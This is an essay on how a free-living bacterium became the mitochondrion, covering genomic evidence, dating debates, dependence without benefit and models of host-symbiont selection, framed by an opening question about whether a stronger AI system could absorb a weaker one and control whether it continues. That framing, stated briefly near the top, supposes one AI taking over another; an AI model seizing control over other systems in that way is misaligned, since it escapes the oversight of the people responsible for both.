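# How the mitochondrion was absorbed by its host cell, and whether one AI system could absorb another in the same way

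## How a free-living bacterium became the mitochondrion

The mitochondrion is a compartment inside the cells of animals, plants, fungi and almost all other complex organisms, and it supplies most of those cells' energy. It descends from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside a host cell about two billion years ago. The host was an archaeon, a member of a group of single-celled organisms that look much like bacteria but form a separate branch of life. Our own cells descend from that host. Biologists call an organism that lives inside the cells of another an endosymbiont, and a working part of a cell an organelle. The mitochondrion went from endosymbiont to organelle as it came to consist largely of proteins that the host makes.

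A stronger AI system could perhaps absorb a weaker one in a similar way, taking over its abilities and deciding whether it continues. Which ties between mitochondrion and host would have counterparts between the two AI systems, and would those ties benefit the weaker one?

### Two genomes in one cell

A genome is an organism's full set of DNA, and most genes in it are recipes for proteins. Animals, plants and fungi are eukaryotes, which means their cells keep nearly all their DNA in a nucleus, a compartment with a membrane around it. Bacteria and archaea have no nucleus, and biologists group them as prokaryotes.

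The mitochondrion still carries a small genome. In humans, this mitochondrial DNA is a ring of about 16,600 letters. It holds genes for 13 proteins and for 24 RNA molecules that help build them, according to the review *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*. The richest mitochondrial genomes known have 66 protein-coding genes, according to *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* (Chen, Stefely and colleagues, 2026). A living bacterium typically has thousands of protein-coding genes.

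Human mitochondria contain more than 1,100 different proteins, and about 99% of them come from genes in the nucleus. The cell copies each of these genes into RNA inside the nucleus, builds the protein in the fluid outside it, and then moves the finished protein into the mitochondrion, a step called protein import. Many of the proteins carry a short sequence at one end that marks them for the mitochondrion. Machinery in the mitochondrion's membranes binds this sequence and pulls the protein in.

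In return, the host gets mainly ATP, a small molecule that cells break down to power nearly everything they do. Mitochondria make it by passing electrons from food along a chain of proteins to oxygen. The energy released pumps protons across a membrane, and as the protons flow back, they drive an enzyme that makes ATP. Mitochondria also assemble clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need in order to work. Some parasites have shrunken mitochondria that no longer make ATP but still build these clusters.

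### How biologists know that it was a bacterium

Biologists once argued over whether mitochondria came from outside the cell or formed within it. According to the textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022), the discovery of mitochondrial DNA ended the argument because it gave researchers sequences to compare. The review *Microbes as Key Players During Evolution* recounts that mitochondrial genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that builds proteins in every living cell, are closest to those of the alphaproteobacteria. If the mitochondrion had formed from the cell's own membranes, its genes should instead look most like those in the nucleus. The alphaproteobacteria are a large group that includes free-living species as well as parasites such as *Rickettsia*, which lives inside the cells of other organisms. The folded inner membranes of mitochondria also resemble the internal membranes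 of some alphaproteobacteria, and related proteins organise both.

Researchers are still unsure which alphaproteobacterium became the mitochondrion. Its lineage may even have split off just before the common ancestor of all known alphaproteobacteria, so the safest description is "a relative of today's alphaproteobacteria." Researchers are more certain about the host, which belonged to the Asgard archaea. They discovered this group only in the past dozen years or so, and its members carry many genes once thought unique to eukaryotes.

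Al Jewari and Baldauf proposed in 2023 that the metamonads, single-celled eukaryotes that live without oxygen, got their reduced organelles from a different bacterium, which would mean a second merger. Záhonová, Doležal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria*. If the proposal were right, metamonads should have few genes of alphaproteobacterial descent, and those few should have no special link to the organelle. Only about 0.5% of all metamonad gene families traced specifically to alphaproteobacteria, but the share was 16% among families whose proteins work in the organelle. The team found no genes of alphaproteobacterial descent in the oxymonads, metamonads that have lost the organelle. A single merger, followed by shrinkage of the organelle and in a few cases its complete loss, best explains this pattern.

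### Did the mitochondrion arrive early or late?

How unequal the partners were at the start depends on what the host was like when the bacterium entered it. In the "mitochondria-early" view, two structurally similar cells joined, and all the other features that distinguish eukaryotes came afterwards. William Martin and Miklós Müller published the best-known version, the hydrogen hypothesis, in 1998. They proposed that a simple archaeon lived on the hydrogen that a bacterium gave off, and that the partnership became permanent. Later proponents added that only mitochondria could have supplied enough energy for a large, complex cell. In the "mitochondria-late" view, the bacterium entered a cell that already had an internal skeleton, inner membranes and at least the beginnings of a nucleus.

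Dating the merger is awkward, because no branching point in the tree of life corresponds to it. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, went at it indirectly. They used a relaxed molecular clock, a statistical method that converts differences between gene sequences into time, allows the rate of change to vary from branch to branch, and uses fossils to pin down certain points. Their dates for the main branchings, in billions of years ago, stand here beside the range of earlier studies:

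| Event | Estimate of 2025 | Earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Host's line splits from its closest known archaeal relatives | 3.05–2.79 | 2.90–2.09 |
| Mitochondrion's line splits from the known alphaproteobacteria | 2.37–2.13 | 2.70–0.91 |
| Last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 | 2.39–0.95 |

The merger must fall between the last two rows. To narrow down the date, Kay and colleagues used duplicated genes. When a gene is duplicated and the two copies take on different jobs, later generations inherit both, and the difference between the copies gives the age of the duplication. The team dated duplications of this kind that happened before the last common ancestor of eukaryotes, in 95 gene families of archaeal origin and 40 of bacterial origin.

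The archaeal genes began to double first. Genes for actin, a protein in the cell's skeleton, began to double about 2.8 billion years ago, and genes for moving material between inner membranes doubled on a similar timetable. The enzyme complex that reads DNA had split into the specialised versions found in a modern nucleus before 2.4 billion years ago. Genes from the alphaproteobacterium began to double only about 2.2 billion years ago, and parts of the protein-import machinery were among the earliest. Kay and colleagues take these bacterial doublings as the sign that the merger was under way. By then, 85% of the archaeal doublings in their sample had happened. The researchers do not conclude that the host was as large or elaborate as a modern eukaryotic cell, and they could not tell whether it could swallow other cells before the bacterium arrived.

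Chen and colleagues found the same order using a different method. They compared the mitochondrial proteins of eight species, predicted those of about 200 more, and used gene trees to estimate when the ancestors of eukaryotes acquired each protein. They took a longer branch before the last common ancestor to mean an earlier acquisition. By this estimate, mitochondrial proteins were acquired later on average than those of the cell's nucleus, skeleton and inner membranes.

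Using branch lengths to date a gene's arrival has a serious problem, though. In *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that branch lengths differed more than a hundredfold among the proteins of the mitochondrion's energy chain, which presumably all arrived together with the bacterium. A bacterial gene probably had to adapt a lot to work in an archaeal cell, which would lengthen its branch regardless of when it arrived. Chen and colleagues checked their method on chloroplasts, the organelles of photosynthesis, and it correctly placed them after mitochondria. This one check is reassuring, but it doesn't explain the hundredfold spread, so their result is best treated as weak support.

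Tobiasson and colleagues favour a late merger on other grounds. They traced the core genes of eukaryotes to their likeliest sources, and Asgard archaea accounted for about half of the statistical weight. The archaeal contribution included genes for copying DNA, building and sorting proteins, and much of metabolism. The alphaproteobacterial contribution was small and almost entirely limited to the mitochondrion. This is direct evidence that the merger was unequal, since the bacterium supplied one essential part of a cell that was otherwise largely the host's. It is weaker evidence that the merger was late, because a gene can come from the host's ancestors and still take on its modern job after the merger.

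The main published objection to the clock dates comes from Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*. Making ATP with oxygen produces reactive molecules that damage DNA. Even on the lowest estimate Speijer cites, one oxygen molecule in 500 becomes one of these. Unlike the archaeon, the bacterium had evolved alongside oxygen and had defences against it. After the merger, the host's genes may therefore have mutated quickly, under strong selection for repair, and a short burst of change would look like a long stretch of time on a molecular clock. The clock could put the host's gene doublings in the right order even if they all happened after the merger. Kay and colleagues date the doubling that produced ARP3, a protein needed for branched actin filaments, to between 2.90 and 2.47 billion years ago, and the merger to no earlier than 2.37 billion years ago. For that doubling to have come after the merger,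 the clock would have to be wrong by at least 100 million years, and probably by several times that. Published clock dates differ from one another by more, so the size of the error is no reason to dismiss the objection.

Speijer also asks why nobody has found a surviving complex host without mitochondria, since some might be expected to have survived if such hosts flourished for hundreds of millions of years. Researchers have found archaea instead. Imachi, Nobu and colleagues (2026), in *Eukaryotes' closest relatives are internally simple syntrophic peptidotrophic archaea*, grew two strains from the archaeal class nearest to eukaryotes, and both have plain interiors. The 2025 preprint of the work, *Eukaryotes' closest relatives are internally simple syntrophic archaea*, described the step from archaeon to eukaryote as steep. But according to the abstract that Cowing (2025) reproduced in *An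 Asgard Archaeon With Internal Membrane Compartments*, another member of the same class has numerous internal vesicles early in the growth of a culture and looks much more like the other Asgard archaea later on. Whether a cell's interior looks plain may therefore depend partly on the stage of growth at which it is examined.

These archaea are relatives of the host, not the host itself. On Kay and colleagues' dates, the host's line evolved separately for 600 to 850 million years before the merger, which is ample time to become complex. The energy argument for an early mitochondrion has also weakened. *Endosymbiosis* cites *Monocercomonoides exilis*, an oxymonad from the guts of chinchillas that has no mitochondria but keeps the usual internal structure of a eukaryotic cell and four beating flagella. Its ancestors did have mitochondria, so it shows only that a complex cell can live without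 them, not that one could have evolved without them.

The evidence better supports a host that was already fairly complex when it took in the bacterium, and Speijer concedes that a large majority of researchers in the field accept this view. The question is not settled, but finding an archaeon with a nucleus and the ability to engulf other cells would do much to settle it.

### Why unrelated partners should fall apart

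Evolutionary biologists class the origin of the mitochondrion as a major evolutionary transition, in which things that could replicate independently become able to replicate only as part of a larger whole. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) quotes this definition from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In other such transitions, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and insects formed colonies with sterile workers. Once the parts can no longer reproduce alone, they have less opportunity to compete with one another, and natural selection can start to act on the whole.

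Biologists call these transitions fraternal when they join relatives and egalitarian when they join unrelated partners. An animal's cells, for example, are relatives because they all descend from one fertilised egg. A skin cell's own line ends with the body, but the cell helps pass on copies of its genes through the eggs or sperm. In an egalitarian transition, each partner's line continues inside the union, but the partners need not be equal in power. The mitochondrion arose through an egalitarian transition, even though the host holds nearly all the genes.

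Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, describe two obstacles to a lasting partnership between an archaeon and a bacterium. The partners are unrelated, so they lack the built-in tendency to cooperate that kinship gives fraternal groups. A pair that reproduces together must also do better than archaea and bacteria that reproduce separately, or the separate ones will crowd it out.

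Selection within the partnership makes a stable union even less likely. If one of a hundred bacteria in a host cell mutates so that it divides faster and does less for the host, its descendants will soon outnumber the rest, even if the cell suffers. Selection on hosts can be just as damaging, since a host that digests its bacteria gets a meal today, and in lean times that may be worth more than whatever the bacteria would have provided later. Zachar and Boza point out that prokaryotes live packed together almost everywhere and have had about 3.5 billion years to merge, yet if the mitochondrion's host was itself a prokaryote, its union with the bacterium is the only known stable one of this kind.

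Something must have held this pair together long enough for their partnership to become permanent. A fate-binding mechanism (not a standard term in biology) is anything that makes one partner's survival or reproduction depend on the other's, whether or not either gains from the arrangement. Three such mechanisms matter most for the mitochondrion.

In one step toward becoming the mitochondrion, the bacterium lost some of its genes and others moved to the host's nucleus. *Endosymbiosis* points out that moving a single essential gene could have been enough to make the bacterium permanently dependent on the host, because it could then no longer live without a protein that only the host made.

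Another is inheritance through one parent. In most species, offspring get their mitochondria only from the mother. Mitochondria therefore have no regular way into an unrelated family of hosts, so their line lasts only as long as their host family does. Mitochondria from different families also seldom meet and compete in the same cell.

The last is that the host controls copying. Nearly all the genes for replicating and maintaining mitochondrial DNA are now in the nucleus, so a mitochondrion can multiply only with enzymes the host supplies.

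## How a partner can become dependent without benefiting

A fate-binding mechanism can leave a partner unable to live alone yet no better off. Law and Dieckmann (1998), in *Symbiosis through exploitation and the merger of lineages in evolution*, define the two outcomes separately. Both definitions compare a species' abundance after it has evolved with its partner to its abundance alone beforehand. The species has become more dependent if it is now less abundant without the partner, and it has come to benefit if it is now more abundant with the partner.

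Biologists can easily mistake dependence for benefit. An ecologist who sees one partner decline when the other is removed would normally call the partnership mutualistic, meaning good for both. A physiologist who finds that all the nutrients flow one way would probably call the same partnership exploitation. Both may have measured correctly, but removing a partner shows only how much the other needs it now.

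### An exploiter and its victim

Law and Dieckmann built a model in which one species evolves to depend on another without benefiting. The two species live on separate resources, and each can survive alone. When individuals from each meet and pair up, resources leak from one (the victim) to the other (the exploiter). Law and Dieckmann do not specify which one lives inside the other.

Two traits evolve in each species, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Leakage is the rate at which a paired individual loses resources to its partner. The exploiter's leakage is zero from the start. Coupling governs how many of a paired individual's offspring are born already paired with an offspring of the partner; the rest are born free. Coupled births are a form of vertical transmission, the passage of a symbiont from parent to offspring, and could turn two species into one reproducing unit. Their rate depends on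 the product of the two species' coupling values, so a value of zero in either species prevents them. Both coupling values start close to zero.

Whether selection favours coupling follows from simple bookkeeping. When a species' numbers are stable, its gains and losses must cancel:

(births − deaths per free individual) × number free + (births − deaths per paired individual) × number paired = 0

If births exceed deaths in one state, deaths must therefore exceed births in the other. A mutant with slightly more of its offspring born paired will spread only if deaths exceed births among free individuals, because it is then better to be born paired. The exploiter meets this condition from the beginning, but the victim does not because it loses resources whenever it is paired, so selection lowers its coupling.

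If the victim can defend itself without losing fitness, mutants that leak less have more offspring, and leakage falls to zero. Pairing then makes no difference to either species, so selection stops acting on coupling and the two remain separate.

The outcome changes if defence makes the victim less able to live alone. Law and Dieckmann gave free victims a death rate of D × exp[ω(s − s₀)²], where s is the victim's present leakage, s₀ its leakage at the start, D its original death rate and ω, which they set to 10, how steeply the death rate rises. The curve is flat at s₀, so early defences raise the death rate only slightly. Cutting leakage by 0.1 raises it by about 11%, but cutting leakage by 0.3 multiplies it by about two and a half. Selection favours each small reduction in leakage because it helps the victim in the paired state. The rising death rate eventually halts the decline in leakage,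 but by then free victims die faster than they reproduce. Victims, like exploiters, now do better paired than free, and coupling rises to its maximum in both.

The simulation produced these abundances:

| | Exploiter | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before evolving together | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| With partner, before evolving together | 7,001 | 1,154 |
| Alone, after evolving together | 4,500 | 212 |
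| With partner, after evolving together | 5,482 | 2,531 |

The victim now depends on its partner because it can barely maintain a population alone. Yet even with the partner, it is 44% less abundant than it once was by itself. The exploiter is 22% more abundant than it was alone, and it could still live alone as well as it did before. It did even better when the two first met, before the victim had evolved any defences.

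The victim also does better at the end than it did at first contact, when its abundance was 1,154. In *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) call the final state mutualistic on similar grounds, because the victim reproduces faster inside the union than it could outside while the exploiter is still present. They grant that it would do best living free with no exploiter. Life before the exploiter arrived is a better baseline for judging whether a union has helped its weaker member, because otherwise an exploiter could create a "benefit" simply by making the alternative worse.

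The victim could avoid becoming dependent if it could switch its defence on when paired and off when free. Its defence would then do it no harm when it lived alone, and selection would not favour coupled births. Law and Dieckmann consider this the most important limit on their result, and they think such control could readily occur. Their model therefore shows that two species can merge under continuing exploitation, but not how often they do.

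A partner can also lose its ability to live alone for reasons unrelated to defence. Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman (2024), in *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis*, describe two ways in which adapting to life inside a host reduces fitness outside it. A mutation that helps inside the host may be harmful outside, or genes needed only outside may decay from disuse. Their clearest example of direct harm is *Vibrio fischeri*, a glowing bacterium that lives in squid. When researchers passed it through new squid hosts, mutations in a single regulatory gene made it better at colonising them and evading their immune defences, but less fit in free-living conditions. In another experiment, however, *V. fischeri* evolved without a host at low or fluctuating pH and became fitter both outside hosts and inside them, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable.

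### Jeon's amoebae

The costly defence in the model is based on a real case. Rod-shaped bacteria spontaneously infected some laboratory amoebae, and the biologist Kwang Jeon kept the two together for five years without selecting for any particular outcome. According to Sørensen and colleagues, the infected amoebae were at first small, slow-growing and sensitive to starvation, and the infection killed some of them. After five years they grew normally, although they carried as many bacteria as before.

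Jeon swapped nuclei between the evolved amoebae and their uninfected ancestors to find out whether the amoebae had changed or the bacteria had simply become milder. A nucleus from the evolved line could no longer survive in a cell without the bacteria, so the amoebae themselves had changed. Before the amoebae and bacteria evolved together, 93% of amoeba clones were viable without the bacteria. Afterwards, according to Law and Dieckmann, only 7% were viable without them and 82% with them.

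The amoebae had become heavily dependent but showed no sign of having benefited. The gap between 93% and 82% is too small to tell us much about whether they ended up worse off, and clone viability is only an indirect measure of abundance. The experiment does show that living cells can come to need an infection within five years, and that the host can be the partner that becomes dependent without benefiting. It doesn't independently confirm the model, because the model's central assumption came from it.

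*Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* (Sullivan, 2017) calls relationships of this kind addictive. The endosymbiont takes over part of a core process in the host cell, or becomes involved in one, and so creates a new need. *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont* describes a possible case, in which a single-celled eukaryote depends on a bacterium carrying what look like several toxin–antitoxin systems. Such a system typically pairs a long-lasting toxin with a short-lived antidote. If these toxins act on the host, a cell that lost its bacteria would run out of antidote first and die, even if the bacteria had never benefited it.

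A partner's effect on its host can change over time, though. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, warn against labelling an endosymbiont a parasite or a mutualist based on a few measured effects. They cite a strain of *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives in insect cells, which went from lowering the fertility of its fruit-fly hosts to raising it within a few decades. Dependence without benefit may therefore be temporary in some partnerships.

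### Did both partners gain from the start?

Mitochondria depend on their hosts, since none live outside a cell. The hosts are nearly as dependent, apart from a few lineages such as the oxymonads. It is much harder to establish whether either partner benefited, because nobody can count the free-living ancestors of either one from two billion years ago. Researchers have to argue from models, living partnerships and genes.

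In the familiar account, both partners gained from the beginning. *Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level* describes the bacterium as supplying energy and nutrients, and the host as supplying food, transport and protection. In the version the biologist Lynn Margulis made famous, the bacterium also removed oxygen that was toxic to its host. In the hydrogen hypothesis, the host, an archaeon, used the bacterium's waste hydrogen. This would have helped the bacterium too, because a build-up of hydrogen makes the reactions that produce it less favourable.

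*Eco-evolutionary modelling of microbial syntrophy indicates the robustness of cross-feeding over cross-facilitation* provides the best support for mutual gain. It models syntrophy, a partnership in which microbes jointly live on something that neither could use alone. In the model, partners eventually prevailed over selfish mutants if they fed on each other's waste and that waste inhibited whichever one produced it. Partners that secreted enzymes to help each other feed did not withstand cheats. An exchange of waste, as the hydrogen hypothesis proposes, could therefore have held an archaeon and a bacterium together before either had evolved a way to stop the other from cheating.

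Zachar and Boza reply that such partners can separate again if another source provides what they need. They also note that no other endosymbiosis is known to have arisen from syntrophy between prokaryotes, and take this as support for an exploitative origin. That second argument is weaker than it looks, because no pair of free-living prokaryotes is known to have produced a comparable union by predation or parasitism either. Their warning against inferring the original relationship from the present one is more persuasive. *Breath-giving cooperation* uses ATP as an example. Mitochondria now export ATP through carrier proteins in their membranes, but this arrangement is the result of later evolution. If the early bacterium had carriers that pumped ATP inwards, it would have drained its host until those carriers reversed direction or others replaced them.

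Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon challenged the assumption of mutual benefit more generally in a 2017 paper subtitled *The feeling is not mutual*. *Endosymbiosis* cites them for the point that even the drawbacks and benefits of mitochondria and chloroplasts depend on the point of reference. Keeling also worked on a living example, which the University of British Columbia described in 2017. The single-celled *Euplotes* cannot survive without the bacterium *Polynucleobacter*, but the bacterium does not benefit from living inside it. *Euplotes* keeps taking up fresh bacteria from the water and discarding the old ones. A defender of mutual gain can answer that hosts have not replaced their mitochondria this way, since they have handed down a single bacterial line for about two billion years. But *Euplotes* shows that a host's need for its bacteria can be a poor guide to whether the bacteria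 benefit.

### Livestock or parasite?

The host may instead have captured the bacterium for its own use. Zachar, Szilágyi and colleagues (2018) modelled a host that swallowed bacteria and delayed digesting some of them, in *Farming the mitochondrial ancestor as a model of endosymbiotic establishment*. Keeping live bacteria put the host at a disadvantage while prey was plentiful, but gave it something to eat when prey ran out. When prey alternated between plentiful and scarce, a stable endosymbiosis evolved over a wide range of conditions, even though the bacteria gave no metabolic help. Zachar and Boza note that the captured bacteria's lineage might also have benefited if conditions outside the host were deadly enough, but the model does not require this.

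Martin (2025), in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, objects that the bacteria in this model are photosynthetic. Such bacteria grow using sunlight, whereas the mitochondrion's ancestor probably ate much the same food as its host, so the model is less relevant to the mitochondrion. Bacteria that eat the host's own food can store some of it for a lean season, but they use up part of it themselves. The objection need not contradict the modellers' statement that the bacteria gave no metabolic help, because the host could still have gained only by eating them. The farming model also needs a host that could already swallow other cells, and nobody has shown that the mitochondrion's host could.

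Living partnerships give the idea of capture firmer support. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism, keeps green algae that pass an estimated 57% of the carbon they fix to their host. Sørensen and colleagues report that the algae grow faster outside the host than inside at every light level, while the host gains from the partnership in bright light and loses in the dark. The algae of reef-building corals can double in 3 days when free, but take 70 to 100 days inside a coral. Slower growth alone does not prove a loss, since a host may shield its algae from viruses or harmful light. But these cases show that a partnership can last even when the exchange of resources slows the captive's growth. In all of them, however, the captive makes food from light and the host consumes it, so Martin's objection applies again.

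The bacterium may instead have exploited the host, at least at first. *Phylogenomic Reconstruction Indicates Mitochondrial Ancestor Was an Energy Parasite* reaches this conclusion by comparing genes. *Organellar Evolution* also proposes that the mitochondrion began as an invading parasite to which the host gradually adapted, whereas chloroplasts began as prey that resisted digestion. On this view, neither organelle arose because it benefited the host. A parasitic origin also explains how the bacterium got in, because a parasite can enter a cell that cannot swallow anything.

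Helpful partnerships often began as parasitism. Sørensen and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the ancestry of 42 beneficial bacterial symbionts, in which 32 had started as parasites, 9 had started as mutualists, and one was unclear. However, most of what biologists know about such histories concerns hosts that were already eukaryotes, and the mitochondrion's host may have been much simpler. Biologists are also unsure which bacteria are the closest relatives of the mitochondrion's ancestor, so inferring its habits from theirs is risky.

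Zachar and Boza concede that no direct evidence supports any of these origins. But an exploitative start is easier to explain, because only one partner has to benefit. In *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) find little direct evidence that both partners benefit even in present-day endosymbioses.

### Did the host gain energy?

The longest-running dispute is over what the host gained. *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* recounts that in 2010 Nick Lane and William Martin compared 12 eukaryotes with 55 prokaryotes and proposed that limited energy had kept prokaryotic genomes small. They argued that mitochondria removed this limit by giving the host enough energy to make and try out many new proteins.

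Lynch and Marinov (2017), in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, found no jump between prokaryotes and eukaryotes in the energy available per unit of cell volume. A gene uses more energy in a eukaryote, but a smaller share of the cell's total, so the cell can support extra genes more easily. Mitochondria also don't give eukaryotes a much larger area of energy-producing membrane than the cell surface alone could have provided.

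Defenders of the energy argument first questioned the data. Gerlitz and colleagues (2018) checked 80 of the 246 literature values behind the comparison in *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*. More than half differed from the cited source or did not appear in it. This makes the smooth trend less trustworthy, but it does not reveal a jump, and the critics said they were not disputing its shape.

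Martin then disputed the calculations. Lynch and Marinov had calculated that making an average amino acid, the building block of proteins, takes 23.5 ATP. Martin puts it at 0.28 ATP for the gut bacterium *E. coli* growing on glucose. The higher figure includes the ATP that the cell could have produced by burning the raw materials instead. In *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, Martin (2026) applied figures calculated this way to a whole cell. One division of *E. coli* would then take 44 billion ATP, but measurements of growing cultures suggest a supply of only about 10.5 billion.

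Lynch's defence, as Martin quotes it, is that these energy figures measure how much an added feature slows cell division. Counting the energy a cell could have released by burning its raw materials is reasonable for a small addition, and in 2025 Martin accepted it for something as minor as a plasmid, a small extra ring of DNA. It fails for a whole cell, because a cell needs amino acids to grow and so cannot burn all its raw materials. Martin is right about the total energy budget, but the comparison of membrane areas does not depend on these figures and still holds after the correction.

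Martin's argument that the host gained energy depends on what the host ate. If host and bacterium lived on the same food, they would have competed for it, and Martin grants that an archaeon that fermented amino acids would have gained little. The gain would have been larger if the host was a methanogen, an archaeon that lives on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, and made all its own amino acids. Making its protein would have taken 43.4 millimoles of ATP per gram of cells. Genes from the bacterium could have let it import ready-made amino acids, which would have reduced this to 19.1 millimoles. The 24.3 millimoles saved would have been more than enough to assemble a second cell's worth of protein.

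The closest cultured relatives of the host feed on peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. This is evidence against the host having been a methanogen, although Martin points to gene comparisons suggesting that the ancestors of these relatives lived on hydrogen. A second difficulty is that the saving comes from the bacterium's genes, which a host could acquire without keeping the bacterium. Martin gives the example of the salt-loving archaea, which descended from methanogens, took in many bacterial genes and changed their diet without gaining an organelle.

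Martin has another explanation for why the bacterium stayed. If the host was a methanogen that drifted away from a geological source of hydrogen, it would have died without a partner that produced hydrogen. This explains why the host came to depend on the bacterium, but the host may have been no better off than when it lived beside the geological source.

Martin also rejects the idea that the host enslaved a helpless bacterium. In the 2026 reply, Martin calls the bacterium "the biochemically stronger partner", because the host adopted the bacterium's way of getting carbon and energy and ended up with bacterial lipids in its membranes. Much of the bacterium's chemistry survived, but an energy budget for the host can't show whether the bacterium's descendants did better than they would have done as free bacteria.

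## When the absorbed partner's interests conflict with the host's

Even when an endosymbiont can no longer live alone, its evolutionary interests, meaning whatever lets it leave more descendants, can differ from its host's. It can leave more descendants by helping its host reproduce, or by multiplying faster than the other endosymbionts in the same cell. Natural selection among the endosymbionts within a cell therefore favors those that copy themselves fastest, while selection among cells favors endosymbionts that help their host.

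Selection within cells and selection between cells can act in opposite directions at the same time. Suppose 20% of the symbionts in one cell are selfish, meaning that they copy themselves faster and do less for the host, and 80% are selfish in another cell of the same size. Fast copying raises these shares to 25% and 84%. If the first cell then leaves four daughters and the second only one, the selfish share across all five daughters falls from 50% to about 37%, even though it rose within both cells.

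Selection among cells often starts late, because a cell with many symbionts or many copies of mitochondrial DNA can tolerate some harmful ones. *Inheritance through the cytoplasm* (Camus, Alexander-Lawrie and colleagues, 2022) notes that a harmful mitochondrial mutation may have little effect until it is present in as many as 80% of a cell's copies. It also describes an experiment on aphids, which depend on *Buchnera* bacteria. When researchers put two strains of *Buchnera* into the same aphids, one strain regularly outcompeted the other, but it was not necessarily the strain that helped the aphid more.

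### How many hosts it takes to make a symbiont helpful

In *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, Lynch and colleagues worked out which level of selection should prevail in the long run if neither partner can live without the other. The result depends on five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of host cells in the population |
| K | Number of symbionts in each host cell |
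| α | How much a host gains when its symbionts become one step more helpful |
| β | How much a symbiont loses, in competition inside the cell, by being one step more helpful |
| m | Chance per generation that a host cell takes in a symbiont from another host |

The parameter m measures horizontal transmission, the movement of symbionts between unrelated hosts. When m is zero, symbionts pass only from parent cell to daughter cell.

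Many sites in the symbiont's genome affect how helpful it is, and each can carry a helpful or a selfish version. The symbiont's helpfulness, s, is the number of helpful sites minus half the total. It multiplies the host's fitness by e^(αs) and the symbiont's fitness inside the cell by e^(−βs), so greater helpfulness benefits the host at the symbiont's expense.

A new mutation starts in a single symbiont and has to take over its cell before it can spread through the host population. Chance plays a large part in this. If a cell has 1,000 symbionts (K = 1,000), a mutation with no effect on competition takes over one time in 1,000. With β at 0.001, a selfish mutation takes over about 2.3 times in 1,000 and a helpful one about 0.3 times in 1,000. The selfish mutation is therefore about 7.4 times as likely to take over, a ratio given by e^(2βK).

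Selection among hosts works the same way in the opposite direction, favouring the helpful version by a factor of e^(2αN). Both exponents contain a population size because selection is more reliable in larger populations, where chance matters less.

Horizontal transmission gives selfish symbionts an additional advantage, since a variant that has won in one cell can go on to compete in others. Lynch and colleagues found that its effect is the same as raising the number of symbionts per cell from K to 2Nm + K. Neither version is favoured overall when the two exponents are equal:

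αN = β(2Nm + K), or N = β(2Nm + K)/α

The symbiont evolves to serve the host if there are more hosts than this threshold, and to exploit it if there are fewer. Because N appears on both sides, the threshold is easier to calculate as N = βK/(α − 2βm).

If α and β are both 0.001 and K is 1,000, the threshold is 1,000 hosts when there is no horizontal transmission. The threshold rises with m, the fraction of host cells that take in a foreign symbiont in each generation, to 2,000 hosts when m is 0.25 and 5,000 when m is 0.4. Once m reaches 0.5, there is no threshold. Each added host then strengthens selection for selfish symbionts as much as selection for helpful ones, and competition among the symbionts already in each cell also favors the selfish ones, so selection favors them overall however many hosts there are.

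Crossing the threshold may change the symbiont only partly. In the example without horizontal transmission, about 27% of the symbiont's sites would carry the helpful version in a population of 500 hosts, and about 88% in a population of 2,000. If selection were ten times stronger at both levels, the same increase in hosts would change the symbiont from almost entirely selfish to almost entirely helpful.

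In very large host populations, the number of symbionts per cell hardly matters, and the outcome depends on whether m is below α/(2β). Microbial populations are often enormous, and if the mitochondrion's host lived in one that large, how often bacteria moved between hosts probably mattered more than how many each host carried.

The formula has some independent support. Lynch and colleagues point out that Motoo Kimura derived the same tipping point in 1983 for altruism within groups. The formula also matched their own simulations as long as mutations were rare. When symbionts mutated quickly, several mutations spread at once and interfered with one another, and more hosts were needed for the symbiont to become helpful.

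A symbiont can evolve to serve its host without benefiting from it. In this model, helping the host always lowers the symbiont's fitness inside the cell. Helpful symbionts spread only because the cells that carry them produce more daughter cells. Lynch and colleagues describe the result as the host exploiting the symbiont.

### When both partners exploit each other

The host can evolve too. Its trait h measures how much it takes from the symbiont, and δ is how much it gains from each step in h. Its full fitness is e^(αs + δh). Taking more always helps the host, so h rises, especially in large host populations. When horizontal transmission is frequent, the symbiont also evolves to take more from the host, and s falls.

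These changes can cancel out. Suppose α and δ are both 0.001, s has fallen to −50 and h has risen to 50. The symbiont's selfishness cuts the host's fitness by about 5%, and what the host takes from the symbiont restores it exactly. Lynch and colleagues call this a stalemate, where both partners have evolved a great deal but the host is no better off than before.

They report that stalemates are common, but the model doesn't require the two effects to be equal. A host can come out ahead if it gains more from each step of taking than it loses to each step of selfishness, and it ends up worse off if it loses more than it gains. How often real partnerships reach a stalemate therefore depends on how closely the two effects match.

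Whether the host appears to benefit also depends on the baseline. Lynch and colleagues compare the host with its condition when the partners were already inseparable but had not yet evolved to exploit each other. Law and Dieckmann compare each species with how it fared alone before the union. A stalemate in Lynch and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that the host has gained nothing since it became dependent, but not whether the union itself was good or bad for it.

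### What the model leaves out

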